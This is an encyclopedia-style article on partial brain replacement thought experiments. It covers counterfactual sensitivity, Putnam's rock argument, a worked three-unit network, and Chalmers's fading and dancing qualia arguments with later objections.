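# Partial brain replacement, counterfactuals and consciousness

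## What it means to replace a part of a brain

Partial brain replacement is a family of thought experiments in the philosophy of mind in which someone removes or takes control of part of a conscious brain and arranges for the rest to receive the same signals as before. Philosophers have discussed such cases in print since about 1980, mostly to work out what consciousness depends on. Some cases concern whether a silicon chip could do for experience what a nerve cell does. Others keep the material the same and concern whether a part's contribution to experience depends on what the part would have done in circumstances that never arose.

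Suppose a woman is looking at a red apple. A laboratory previously recorded the activity of every nerve cell in a patch of her visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles sight, while she looked at a similar apple. The laboratory is now using that recording to drive the same patch, and by chance each cell fires exactly when it would have fired without interference. The rest of her brain gets its usual signals, and she says that she sees a red apple. If the apple on the table had been a lemon, the patch would still have produced apple signals. Does she experience seeing the apple, just as she would have without the recording?

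*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a small simulated version of the case, with five neurons that all fire under green light. When their recorded activity was played back to them under the same green light, they fired as before, but the network could no longer respond differently to red or blue.

### Experience and organization

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) use "consciousness" to mean that there is something it is like to be a system, a phrase they take from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Experience in this sense includes the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate. Philosophers call its felt qualities, such as the look of red, qualia. The woman names the apple, but it is uncertain whether she also experiences the look of red.

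Saying what a replacement leaves unchanged requires a description of the brain that does not mention what it is made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) provides one, called functional organization. It specifies only the number of components, the number of possible states for each component, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. A physical system realizes this organization if it can be divided into that many parts, each with that many possible states, and the causal dependencies among the parts match those in the description. A system of nerve cells can do this, and in principle a silicon system could too.

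A brain has many organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. At a very coarse grain, it is a system of two components, the hemispheres. Chalmers works at a grain fine enough to determine how the system behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, he points out, a sleeping twin might count as his isomorph, even though the twin does not share his experiences. Chalmers uses a thought experiment in which chips replace neurons one by one to defend the claim that functional isomorphs always have the same experiences.

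A dependency relation specifies what a component would do under every combination of inputs, including combinations that never arise. The cells in the patch driven by the recording no longer depend on the cells that send them input. So at the level of individual neurons, the woman with the recording is not a functional isomorph of the same woman undisturbed, even though none of her neurons fires differently. Anyone who thinks that experience follows organization, defined this way, has some reason to think her experience might have changed. The example could also be a reason to doubt the definition.

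### Why a computation includes what never happened

A system's run is the sequence of states it passes through over a stretch of time. Runs match too easily to define when two systems share an organization, as Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). His argument is a main reason why philosophers include counterfactuals, facts about what would have happened, in the definition of a computation. Under a simpler definition that required only matching runs, the woman's recording would not change the organization.

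Putnam argued against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation. He considered finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite list of states and a table that fixes which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock. He divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stretches. Radiation from outside keeps disturbing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, and each minute has its own collection of states, s1 to s7. An automaton might alternate between two states, A and B. If A corresponds to the rock being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and B to its being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through A B A B A B A, as the automaton's table requires. A mapping can be constructed in the same way for any other sequence. If matching an automaton's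 sequence of states were enough to run it, the rock would be running every automaton without inputs, and if one of those automata sufficed for a mind, the rock would have a mind.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, puts a counter in place of the rock, something like the mileage counter of a car, which makes the mapping easier to see. His automaton cycles through three states, q1, q2 and q3. The counter clicks from c1 up to c6. Map c1 and c4 to q1, c2 and c5 to q2, and c3 and c6 to q3:

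| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 |
| Automaton | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 |

On the strength of the bottom row, the counter "runs" the automaton twice round. (Bishop's own aim is to show that counterfactuals make no difference to experience, which he does with a robot that gradually loses the unused branches of its program.)

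Chalmers's answer to Putnam is that such a mapping captures only one run of an automaton. An automaton's table is a set of conditionals: if the system were in state p, it would go into state q, however it had come to be in p. Putnam's rock fails to meet these conditionals in two ways. Its transitions are unreliable, since slightly different surroundings could have put it into some other state. And nothing in the rock corresponds to the table entries that the run did not use.

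Chalmers then concedes part of the point. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can satisfy all the conditionals of any automaton without inputs. Bishop's counter is such a clock, so it does implement the small cycle in the table, as long as the clicks and the mapping continue. Chalmers takes this to show a limitation of automata without inputs. Their whole structure is a line of states that ends in a loop, or a few such lines, and he thinks this makes them unsuitable for describing a mind.

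The counter fails once the machine it is mapped to takes an input. Bishop uses Alan Turing's example of a wheel with three positions, which turns one place at each tick while its brake is off and stays put while the brake is on. With the brake off throughout, the wheel goes q1 q2 q3 q1 q2 q3, and the counter matches it. If somebody had put the brake on at the third tick, the wheel would have stayed at q3, but the counter would have gone on to c4, which the mapping labels q1. So the counter matches one run of the wheel, but its states don't depend on the brake as the wheel's do. Chalmers thinks the same of a videotape of his life, which would go through the right sequence of states but would not be a cognitive system, because it could not go through any other sequence.

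Adding inputs to the definition of implementation still leaves it too permissive. Chalmers shows that a system with a dial and a record of every input it has received implements any automaton with the right relation of inputs to outputs, however different the two are inside. He therefore requires the machine's state to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, the state is a list of component states, each component occupies its own region of the physical system, and the table fixes how each one depends on the others. He finds that this definition still admits a contrived system in which every part stores the state of every other part at each step. With three parts, the system triples in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. He would like to exclude this system and suggests a couple of possible ways to do so, but leaves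 the matter open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a different condition, due to Anderson and Piccinini (2024). Every physical state that stands for a computational state must carry exactly as much information about the machine's course as that computational state does. The counter fails this condition with or without inputs, because c4 carries the information that the machine is on its second lap and q1 does not. So Chalmers would accept that the counter implements the bare cycle and Anderson and Piccinini would not, but both require more for computation than a match between two runs. Whether experience depends on computation in this demanding sense is a separate question.

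### Working substitutes, playback parts and boundary signals

There are several ways to replace the function of part of a brain, and they differ in what they preserve besides the sequence of activity that actually occurs.

A working substitute responds to every input as the original would. The standard example is Chalmers's silicon neuron. Transducers take in electrical signals and chemical ions, a chip computes what the neuron would have done, and the device converts the result back into electrical and chemical output. Replacing one neuron with this device preserves the brain's organization at the level of neurons.

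When the replaced part is larger, such as a whole patch of cortex, a device could respond exactly as the part would but work quite differently inside. Similarly, two machines could both print zero for every number they receive, even though only one first does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime. Such a device would preserve the brain's organization at the level of patches but change it at the level of neurons. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), if the organization that matters includes internal mechanisms such as feedback loops, a giant look-up table with the right responses counts as equivalent only if it also physically realizes those mechanisms.

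A playback part emits a prerecorded sequence of outputs whatever its input. It matches the original in one run, either by luck or because whoever made the recording could foresee the input. The woman's driven patch is a playback part, even though it consists of her own living cells, because a lemon would not change its outputs.

A part can also be removed without putting anything in its place, while an outside source supplies the rest of the brain with boundary signals, the signals that the missing part would have sent. *Does neural computation feel like something?* reports a simple instance in the five-neuron simulation. With no light on, the apparatus that played the recording supplied one of the neurons with the same current that it would have received from its silent input cells. Whether the counterfactual dependencies are preserved depends on the source of the signals. An outside computer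 that calculated the signals moment by moment from what the rest of the brain was sending would preserve those dependencies, and would differ from a working substitute mainly in its location. A stored list of signals would preserve none of them. In both cases, there is no activity where the part used to be, whereas the woman's cells still fire.

### A network of three units

A network small enough to work by hand makes the differences exact. It has three units, A, B and C, each of which is either on (1) or off (0), and one input, I. Time goes in steps, and the rules are:

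A(t+1) = I(t)

B(t+1) = A(t)

C(t+1) = A(t) OR B(t)

Unit A copies the input one step late, unit B copies A one step late, and unit C is on if A or B was on one step earlier. The units are the three components of a combinatorial state automaton, and these rules are its dependency relations. Every unit starts at 0, and the inputs at times 0 to 3 are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

| Time | Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
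| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From time 1 to time 4, B goes 0, 1, 1, 0 and C goes 0, 1, 1, 1. Any device that copies A one step late would be a working substitute for B. If we instead replace B with a tape that emits 0, 1, 1, 0 whatever A does, every entry in the table stays the same, because C still follows its own rule and receives the same inputs from the tape as it would have from B.

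With other inputs the two networks sometimes come apart:

| Inputs at times 0 to 3 | C in the intact network, times 1 to 4 | C with B on tape, times 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 (actual) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

If the input at time 1 had been 0, A and B would both have been off at time 3 in the intact network, so C would have been off at time 4. In the taped network, the tape would still have had a 1 at time 3, so C would have been on at time 4. If instead the input at time 0 had been 0, C's sequence of states would have differed from the actual run, but it would have been the same in both networks. This is because, although B would have been off at time 2 in the intact network while the tape had a 1, A would have been on, and C needs only one of them to be on.

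A system is counterfactually sensitive if it would have behaved differently, in the right way, had its input been different. The taped network keeps only some of this sensitivity. The fourth input comes too late to reach C by time 4, which leaves eight possible settings of the first three. C behaves the same in both networks under five of these settings and differently under three. The count depends on which run was recorded. If the tape came from a run with no input, in which B stays at 0, C would behave the same under four settings and differently under four. Whichever run is used, B's rule is gone and the rules for A and C are intact.

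The tape also changes one causal link in the actual run, although the table of states stays the same. In the intact network, B comes on at time 2 because A was on at time 1, whereas in the taped network there is a 1 at time 2 because somebody put it on the tape. The apparatus in the five-neuron simulation, by contrast, compares each neuron with the recording and injects current only where the two differ. When the recording matches, it injects nothing, and the ordinary causes produce every state.

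### The activity view and the dispositional view

Two views of experience differ on the woman and her apple, and would also differ on the taped network if anything so small had experiences.

On the activity view, experience depends only on what actually happens in the system. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), Maudlin starts from the fact that experiences happen at particular times. If Sam had a toothache at 12:05, it is natural to think that what was happening in Sam's brain at 12:05 determined the toothache. Maudlin concludes that two physical systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same kinds of experience over that period, if they have any. *Conscious Computations* presents this as a principle that computationalists generally accept, although on definitions like Chalmers's, a computation includes conditionals about things that do not happen. Campero and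 colleagues list the same tension among the objections to digital consciousness, since computation depends on counterfactuals and, according to the objector, consciousness does not.

On the dispositional view, experience also depends on what the system would have done given other inputs. This follows if experience depends on functional organization and functional organization includes dependency relations. On this view, a being can be conscious without actually receiving varied input. Chalmers considers people who are blind, deaf and paralysed and take in almost nothing. Stimulating such a person's visual cortex would change their internal state in interesting ways, and Chalmers takes that sensitivity as the evidence that a cognitive system is present.

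Each view needs more detail before it can be applied to every case. Someone who holds the activity view has to decide whether "what actually happens" means only the states or also which state caused which. The choice matters because the taped network matches the intact one only in its states. Those who hold the dispositional view must decide which parts' dispositions count. This is hardest to decide for idle machinery, meaning parts that do nothing in the actual run but would act if the input were different. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* keeps counterfactuals in the account but excludes physically idle devices from the system's current causal structure, however well an observer can describe what they would have done in another setup.

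If experience depends only on which cells fire and when, the woman sees the apple exactly as she would have without the recording. If it also depends on what her brain would have done with a lemon in front of her, her experience may be different, though it is unclear how. Most of her brain still responds as it always did. She might lack only one component of her experience, such as the redness, or the whole experience might be dimmer.

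## Neurons replaced one by one with working chips

When each neuron is replaced with a working chip, only the material changes, so the dispute between the activity view and the dispositional view is irrelevant here. Chalmers argues that this change does not affect experience, and most later writing on gradual replacement responds to his argument.

### Organizational invariance

Chalmers claims that functional isomorphs have the same experiences, and he calls this the principle of organizational invariance. Under this principle, a silicon isomorph of someone looking at a red apple would be conscious and would also see the same red.

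The principle concerns the laws of nature. Physicalists think experience is nothing over and above a physical process, while many dualists think a contingent law connects the two. Both can accept the principle, because it specifies only which physical properties experience goes with. Chalmers grants that a silicon isomorph with no experience is intelligible, and perhaps logically possible, but he denies that it is naturally possible, that is, possible under the actual laws of nature. He points out that a world without relativity is also intelligible, and that this is no evidence against the theory.

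Opponents of the principle often describe an isomorph so strange that it seems absurd to call it conscious. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized like the neurons of a brain, and John Searle imagined a system of water pipes. Philosophers call these cases of absent qualia. In cases of inverted qualia, the isomorph is conscious but has a blue experience where the original has a red one, for example. Chalmers answers Block that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. He thinks trading such intuitions leads to a stand-off, which he tries to break with gradual replacement. He does not claim a proof, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. His fading qualia argument addresses only absent qualia, and for inverted qualia he uses a switch between a neural circuit and its silicon copy.

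### Early versions of the scenario

Philosophers were writing about neuron replacement fifteen years before Chalmers's paper. In Zenon Pylyshyn's 1980 version, microchips gradually replace a subject's neurons. According to *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Pylyshyn wanted to preserve the causal relations among the neurons while eliminating the biological material. On this account, consciousness persists because it is one of the functional properties that the chips preserve by definition. Block and Searle would not accept that consciousness is a functional property, so the scenario needs a further argument to persuade them. Chalmers also lists a 1980 paper by Savitt among the early treatments.

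Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, used tiny people instead of chips to argue against Searle, who had denied that simulating a brain's neurons would be enough for a mind. These homunculi take over from the neurons of a man called Fred. After a trillion or so operations, none of the original matter of Fred's brain remains. Each homunculus listens to the others to work out what state its neuron would have been in, then calls out that state. Most have put away the tools they used on neighbouring neurons, but the rest also read the neurons that bring signals into Fred's "brain" and adjust those that carry signals out.

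Chalmers then has fewer and fewer homunculi do the work, with written records of each component's state, until only one is left. The result is close to Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating symbols that he does not understand. Chalmers accepts that if the marks on paper preserve the causal organization, the system has the original experiences, though he does not think the homunculus has them.

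Searle used gradual replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) to support the opposite conclusion. He described a patient whose experience shrinks to nothing as chips replace neurons, while behaviour stays normal.

### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms and a throbbing headache. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this person Dave, which is a convenient name for setting out the steps:

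1. Suppose that a functional isomorph of Dave could lack experience altogether because it is made of silicon. Call it Robot.
2. A series of systems connects Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the system before it, and all of them are functional isomorphs of Dave.
3. Dave has vivid experience and Robot has none. So either vivid experience disappears between two neighbouring systems, or experience fades along the series.
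4. It is implausible that replacing one neuron could make vivid experience disappear.
5. If experience fades, some system in the middle is conscious but has much weaker experiences than Dave. Call it Joe. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe sees tepid pink.
6. Since Joe is a functional isomorph of Dave, he says and judges the same things, including that he is having a bright red experience.
7. Joe is therefore a conscious and rational being who is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
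8. It is implausible that a conscious, rational being whose mechanisms are working normally could be so wrong.
9. So it is implausible that experience fades, and therefore implausible that Robot lacks experience.

Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection can link them, so biochemical signals are needed only where chips meet living tissue. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, chips can replace them too.

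Chalmers gives several reasons against sudden disappearance. If replacing one neuron could end experience, switching back and forth between that neuron and its chip would make a whole field of experience blink in and out. Any threshold, such as 50 percent or 25 percent neurons, would be arbitrary. Experimenters could also replace the neuron a few molecules at a time, and then replacing just a few molecules would end the experience. He adds that no known fundamental law contains jumps of this kind. Mogensen finds the blinking objection less convincing, because some researchers think ordinary experience already consists of discrete frames with gaps between them, and nobody would be there to notice a gap.

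Sebastián and Martínez (2024) tried to show how gradual replacement could produce an abrupt loss. Mogensen reports their equation for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L corresponds to the number of active neurons. H stays constant when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at H = 0 and where H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. When L = 0, there is a stable vivid state at H = 1. As L decreases towards −1/4, the value of H in this state falls to about 0.71. Below −1/4 the state no longer exists, and H drops towards zero.

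Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He also points out that H still passes through every value on its way to zero, so there is no true jump. The fall from 1 to 0.71 is also a problem, because it is itself a fading of experience, and a system near the threshold would already be making a milder version of Joe's mistake.

### Why Joe cannot notice

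The argument depends most on the claim that Joe's judgments are the same as Dave's because his functional organization is the same. If Joe could notice that the colours had faded, his case would be no stranger than falling asleep. Experience also fades as a person falls asleep, but her functioning changes too, and she does not usually judge that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, a dog's poorer experience of colour goes with a poorer ability to tell colours apart. Joe, however, can still discriminate all the wavelengths that Dave can, and he judges that he experiences these differences even though many of the shades look alike to him.

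What Joe says at this game depends only on the signals that actually reach the rest of his brain and his muscles. Chips that sent the right signals by luck would make him say the same things. Chalmers needs working chips because he wants Joe to be as rational as Dave, including in how Joe would answer questions that nobody asks him.

Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that something is wrong. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his voice say, out of his control, "I see a red object in front of me." In this version, the patient's beliefs about his experience are true but have no effect on what he does.

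Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support the new beliefs. The remaining neurons are in the same states as they would be in Dave, where they help to support thoughts about a nice basketball game. Searle presumably doesn't think that the silicon supports the patient's horror either. So nothing physical in the patient corresponds to the change from enjoying the game to feeling trapped in a horror film. The patient therefore cannot have the new beliefs unless beliefs can change independently of everything happening in the brain.

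Chalmers's reply is a good one to anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on how the brain functions, as most philosophers who discuss these cases do. A dualist who thinks that beliefs can change without any change in functioning could still accept Searle's description. The reply also leaves Joe's predicament as odd as before, because Joe, though not horrified, is still wrong about his experience.

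Searle also considers the possibility that the chips gradually paralyse the patient. Chalmers sets this case aside because chips that cause paralysis have not preserved the brain's organization.

### People who deny that they are blind

Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. In blindness denial, also called Anton syndrome, a person who cannot see insists that she can, though she probably has no visual experience. If this happens, Joe's mistake is not obviously implausible.

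Chalmers replies that these patients' mechanisms for forming beliefs are damaged. The patients invent explanations and reason badly, and someone with such damage might believe almost anything. Joe, by contrast, is sensible in conversation and draws the same inferences as Dave. Chalmers claims only that a rational system with unimpaired mechanisms cannot be so wrong.

In a 2023 book, Block questioned whether Joe's mechanisms are unimpaired. Joe's introspection gives him the wrong answer every time, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers says Joe's processes work as well as Dave's because the two are functional isomorphs. Block objects that this begs the question, because if a brain's material can affect experience, it could also affect whether introspection works properly, even when the functional organization stays the same. Mogensen agrees that the premise about introspection needs a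 firmer basis, but he finds Joe's situation so bizarre that he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

The patients therefore show that a conscious person can be wrong on this scale. But a believer in fading qualia needs this to be possible without any change in functional organization, which the patients don't show.

### Vague boundaries and whole patterns

The series from Dave to Robot resembles the sorites paradox. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Some critics think the fading qualia argument relies on the same trick. Chalmers answers that the paradox ignores the borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps, whereas he allows that experience might fade gradually. He rejects the intermediate cases because Joe would be mistaken about his own experience. Mogensen accepts that the argument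 never assumes that a conscious system always stays conscious when it loses one neuron. But he thinks vagueness can still help an opponent by allowing a different account of what the intermediate cases are like.

Mogensen considers a biological theory on which Dave's experience is a particular pattern of activity across his whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity, because there is no exact amount of neural tissue that a thing must contain to count as a brain. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it bit by bit with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else.

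Similarly, in the middle of the series it is indeterminate whether the system has Dave's vivid experience, but determinate that it has no other experience. Joe never determinately sees tepid pink, so he is a borderline case of a conscious person, not a conscious person who is wrong about what he sees. He might wrongly insist that he is definitely conscious, but anyone who thinks Robot lacks experience already accepts that Robot would wrongly insist on this too. Chalmers's premise is about the judgments of conscious beings, and no conscious being in Mogensen's account is a counterexample to it.

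Suppose, for illustration, that acceptable definitions of a brain differ in the minimum percentage of neural tissue they require, from 30 to 70 percent. A system that is 80 percent neural then has Dave's experience on all of these definitions, one that is 60 percent neural has it on three quarters of the range, one that is 40 percent neural on a quarter, and one that is 20 percent neural on none. On one version of supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, these fractions are degrees of truth. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less true that the system has Dave's experience, but the experience in question remains equally vivid.

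There are no two neighbouring systems where, on every definition, the first has the experience and the second lacks it. So it is not true of any particular pair that experience disappears between them. But every definition puts the boundary somewhere, so supervaluationism counts it as true that there is some such pair. Mogensen acknowledges this and, for anyone who finds it troubling, also argues that sudden disappearance would not be so bad.

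His analogy is a sentence written in pencil, "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks," copied out repeatedly with less and less pressure. The writing grows fainter until no sentence is left on the page, but until then the socks it describes stay just as bright. Experience might likewise keep presenting bright uniforms while whatever does the presenting decays. When people examine their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blue of the sky and seldom to the experience itself, so Joe's failure to notice the decay would not be baffling.

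The analogy makes sudden disappearance easier to understand, but it doesn't fit in one respect. Faint writing is harder to read, whereas everything in Joe's brain works as well as it does in Dave's. Only the proportion of neural tissue has declined. Someone who doesn't already think this proportion matters has no reason to call the change decay.

In a 2006 paper, Nick Bostrom gave another account of Joe, in which Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are. Mogensen replies that this does not settle what happens at the end of the series. If the quality stays the same all the way to Robot, then Robot is conscious. If it stays the same only until the last step, then vivid experience suddenly disappears at that step.

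Mogensen's own account faces a harder case if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. A biological theorist might expect this to produce partial consciousness, in which Joe has Dave's sounds and headache but no visual experience. Joe would then be blind but convinced that he could see, and Chalmers's argument would apply again. To avoid this, Mogensen needs an assumption he calls neural holism, which is that the activity that encodes the headache produces an experience only as part of a larger pattern that brings together information from across the brain. If it is indeterminate whether that larger pattern is brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether Joe has the headache. Mogensen therefore cannot say that only the biological part of Joe is conscious.

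Mogensen argues that this does not imply that people with damage to the visual cortex have no experience at all. He says the larger pattern in their case contains no visual information and is clearly made of brain activity, whereas the pattern in Joe contains visual information that is partly carried by silicon.

Many philosophers reject holism, but Mogensen points out that Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats. Mogensen also argues that a common reason for rejecting holism, the acceptance of a local theory of consciousness, would damage Chalmers's argument in another way. On Victor Lamme's theory, for example, local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity might not be available for introspection, so a healthy person could be wrong about what she sees. Those who reject holism for reasons unrelated to local theories can still use the fading qualia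 argument.

Mogensen has shown that a biological theorist can deny that Robot is conscious without supposing that anyone conscious is as confused as Joe. The theorist must then accept borderline cases of experience, which Chalmers and several others find unintelligible or at least very counterintuitive. Mogensen thinks that ruling them out in advance would nearly beg the question, since anyone who identifies experience with brain activity should expect experience to be vague if brain activity is.

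### Whether to trust introspection halfway through

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider turned gradual replacement into a test that a person could take. In her Chip Test, doctors suppress activity in a small region of the subject's brain and let a chip do its work while the subject introspects. If part of her experience has gone, she tells the doctors and they stop. If they manage to replace her whole brain without her noticing any loss, Schneider concludes that the chips can support consciousness. A failure would be less conclusive, because the wiring might be at fault.

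Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test should not convince the people it is meant for. Anyone who wants the test already suspects that a fully silicon brain might claim to be conscious when it is not. If its reports are unreliable, it is unclear why the reports of a subject who is 90 percent silicon should be any better. Replacing the neurons slowly does not help, since people can fall into error gradually as well as suddenly.

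They think this problem arises on any view of introspection. Some philosophers hold that a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about. On that view, someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious should also doubt that the subject is introspecting, since the subject may just be producing the same words by another process. Others think introspection is a fallible process that gathers information about a person's mental states. On their view, the doubter should worry that the process has gone wrong.

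Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose the brain has an introspection module, which checks for experiences by querying other regions. Doctors replace region B, which normally hosts the feeling of thirst, with a chip. When the module queries the chip, the chip returns the signal that the neurons would have sent. After careful reflection, the subject concludes that she still feels thirsty. She would conclude this whether or not the chip supported any feeling of thirst.

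Schneider relies on the subject's testimony, whereas Chalmers works out what Joe will say from Joe's functional organization, and would expect him to say it even if the colours had faded. If the chips are perfect working substitutes, Schneider's test cannot detect a loss, because the subject will report that nothing has changed whatever happens to her experience. Chalmers's argument depends instead on the general claim that rational, conscious beings are not wrong on such a scale.

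The example of region B also challenges this general claim. It describes how someone could be wrong about her experience even though every part of her introspective mechanism worked as usual. Chalmers supports the claim with familiar cases, in which conscious beings can generally judge their experiences accurately, but all of those cases involve brains made entirely of neurons. Someone who thinks that neurons are essential to experience would expect introspection to become unreliable when chips replace them, and can explain why. For someone undecided, Joe's mistake still counts against the view that neurons are essential, because it would mean that people's beliefs about their experiences are accurate only while their brains are made of the right material.

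Schneider doesn't expect real chips to be perfect substitutes for neurons. She thinks silicon clearly won't match the brain's organization at the smallest scales, but leaves open whether it could at larger ones. Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for her test when the chips are imperfect. Replacing neurons gradually, with introspective checks, might reveal that a chip has changed the brain's internal organization. Such a change would be hard to detect from outside if the whole brain were replaced at once. This could matter to people who think consciousness requires a particular kind of internal organization, such as proponents of integrated information theory.

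### Whether a chip could do everything a neuron does

Every version of the argument assumes that a device could respond exactly as a neuron would. Parra (2025) argues that it could not in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, an informal essay posted to an online forum. He thinks the idea depends on treating neurons as simple switches that add up their inputs and either fire or don't. In real neurons, the branching fibres that receive signals also perform computations. Neurons influence one another through the electric field around them (ephaptic coupling) as well as through synapses. Parra also mentions the cell's internal skeleton and possible quantum effects. As evidence for quantum effects, he cites a finding that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin are much less effective anaesthetics than those without it.

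Parra's main argument is that the brain's electromagnetic field allows nearly instantaneous processing, and that a device that had to calculate the field's effects could not keep up. A self-driving car that took seconds to recognize a pedestrian would not be equivalent to one that took milliseconds, even if both always got the right answer. He claims that simulating even some simple systems in enough detail would take longer than the age of the universe. But he gives no calculation for a neuron, and it is unclear how much of this detail affects what a neuron does to the rest of the brain.

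Mitchell Porter, who is sympathetic to quantum theories of mind, replied to Parra that these processes show only that the emulator has to be more fine-grained. Parra answered that if consciousness is a substance of some kind, an emulation that leaves out any of its finer levels will not be that substance. This changes the subject from whether a chip could do everything a neuron does to whether doing so would be enough, which Parra denies.

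Derek Shiller raised a difficulty like Joe's. If experience depends on quantum effects, people's beliefs about their experience should be sensitive to those effects, but there is no obvious mechanism that would make them so. Parra expects that the mechanism will not be obvious.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, also think the material matters, but their reasons have little to do with how well chips perform. They take experience to be fundamental and a living body, which metabolizes and maintains itself, to be the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. In their view, a machine without these processes is at best a functional mimic. They would presumably say this of a brain made of perfect silicon neurons, so they reject organizational invariance itself. They describe the independence of mind from material as a debatable metaphysical hypothesis. The fading qualia argument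 supports that hypothesis, and someone who rejects the hypothesis still has to say what Joe's experience is like.

Chalmers has two replies to doubts about feasibility. If the obstacles are merely technical, such as a lack of space in the skull for the chips, gradual replacement would still be possible between some pairs of systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those. If silicon cannot do what a neuron does, perhaps because no computation could reproduce it, then a human brain has no silicon isomorphs. The principle would then have no consequences for silicon brains, so they could not be counterexamples to it. Mogensen likewise notes that the principle could be true even if every possible isomorph of a brain is made of neurons, glia and the like.

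This defends the principle, but it leaves open whether any real silicon device would be conscious. Applying the principle to a device requires showing that it has the right organization at a fine enough grain. For example, if the electric field around a neuron affects how neighbouring neurons behave, the field is part of the brain's pattern of causal dependence, and the replacement has to reproduce its effects. If the field never affects what any component does, the replacement can leave it out, and the field could affect experience only if the principle is false.

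The chips' speed matters most during the replacement. A single chip among living neurons has to respond as quickly as they do, or their activity will change. A brain made entirely of chips could run slowly without changing the order of its internal events, but it would be too slow for an ordinary body and environment.

Real devices also make errors. A chip that gives the neuron's response 99 times out of 100 is not strictly a working substitute, and a brain built from such chips might not be a functional isomorph of Dave. Joe's judgments would then not be guaranteed to match Dave's, and he might even notice that the uniforms looked pink.

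## A switch between a neural circuit and its silicon copy

If the fading qualia argument succeeds, any functional isomorph of a conscious person is also conscious, but it might still see blue where the person sees red. The argument does not rule this out, because the systems in between would not be badly mistaken about their experience. A system halfway between someone who sees red and someone who sees blue might see purple, just as vividly and with just as many distinct shades. It would call the colour "red", but so would the fully inverted system, and anyone who thinks inversion is possible already accepts that. Chalmers therefore uses a second thought experiment, dancing qualia, to argue against inversion.

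### Ten stages and a backup circuit

Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that he sees an apple as red while his silicon isomorph sees it as blue. Surgeons could turn his brain into the isomorph's in ten stages, replacing a tenth of it each time. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the experience by an amount that a person could ordinarily notice. The systems just before and just after that stage differ in at most a tenth of their makeup. For simplicity, Chalmers takes the first to be himself, calls the second Bill, and supposes that Bill sees blue.

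Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, along with a switch. Both circuits always receive signals from the rest of the brain, so each goes through the states it would go through if it were in use. The switch determines which one of them sends signals back.

At first the neural circuit is in use and Chalmers sees red. When somebody flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over. Chalmers is now more or less the same system as Bill, so he should see blue. Flipping the switch back should restore the red, and flipping it repeatedly should make his experience alternate between the two colours.

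However, he notices nothing. The two circuits send the same signals, so the rest of his brain does what it would have done if nobody had touched the switch. He isn't startled or distracted, or even disposed to say that something strange is happening. If judgments depend on how the brain functions, he doesn't judge that anything has changed. Chalmers finds it entirely implausible that a rational person could pay full attention to an apple while her experience of it switched from red to blue, and be unable to notice. He concludes that the isomorph would see red all along.

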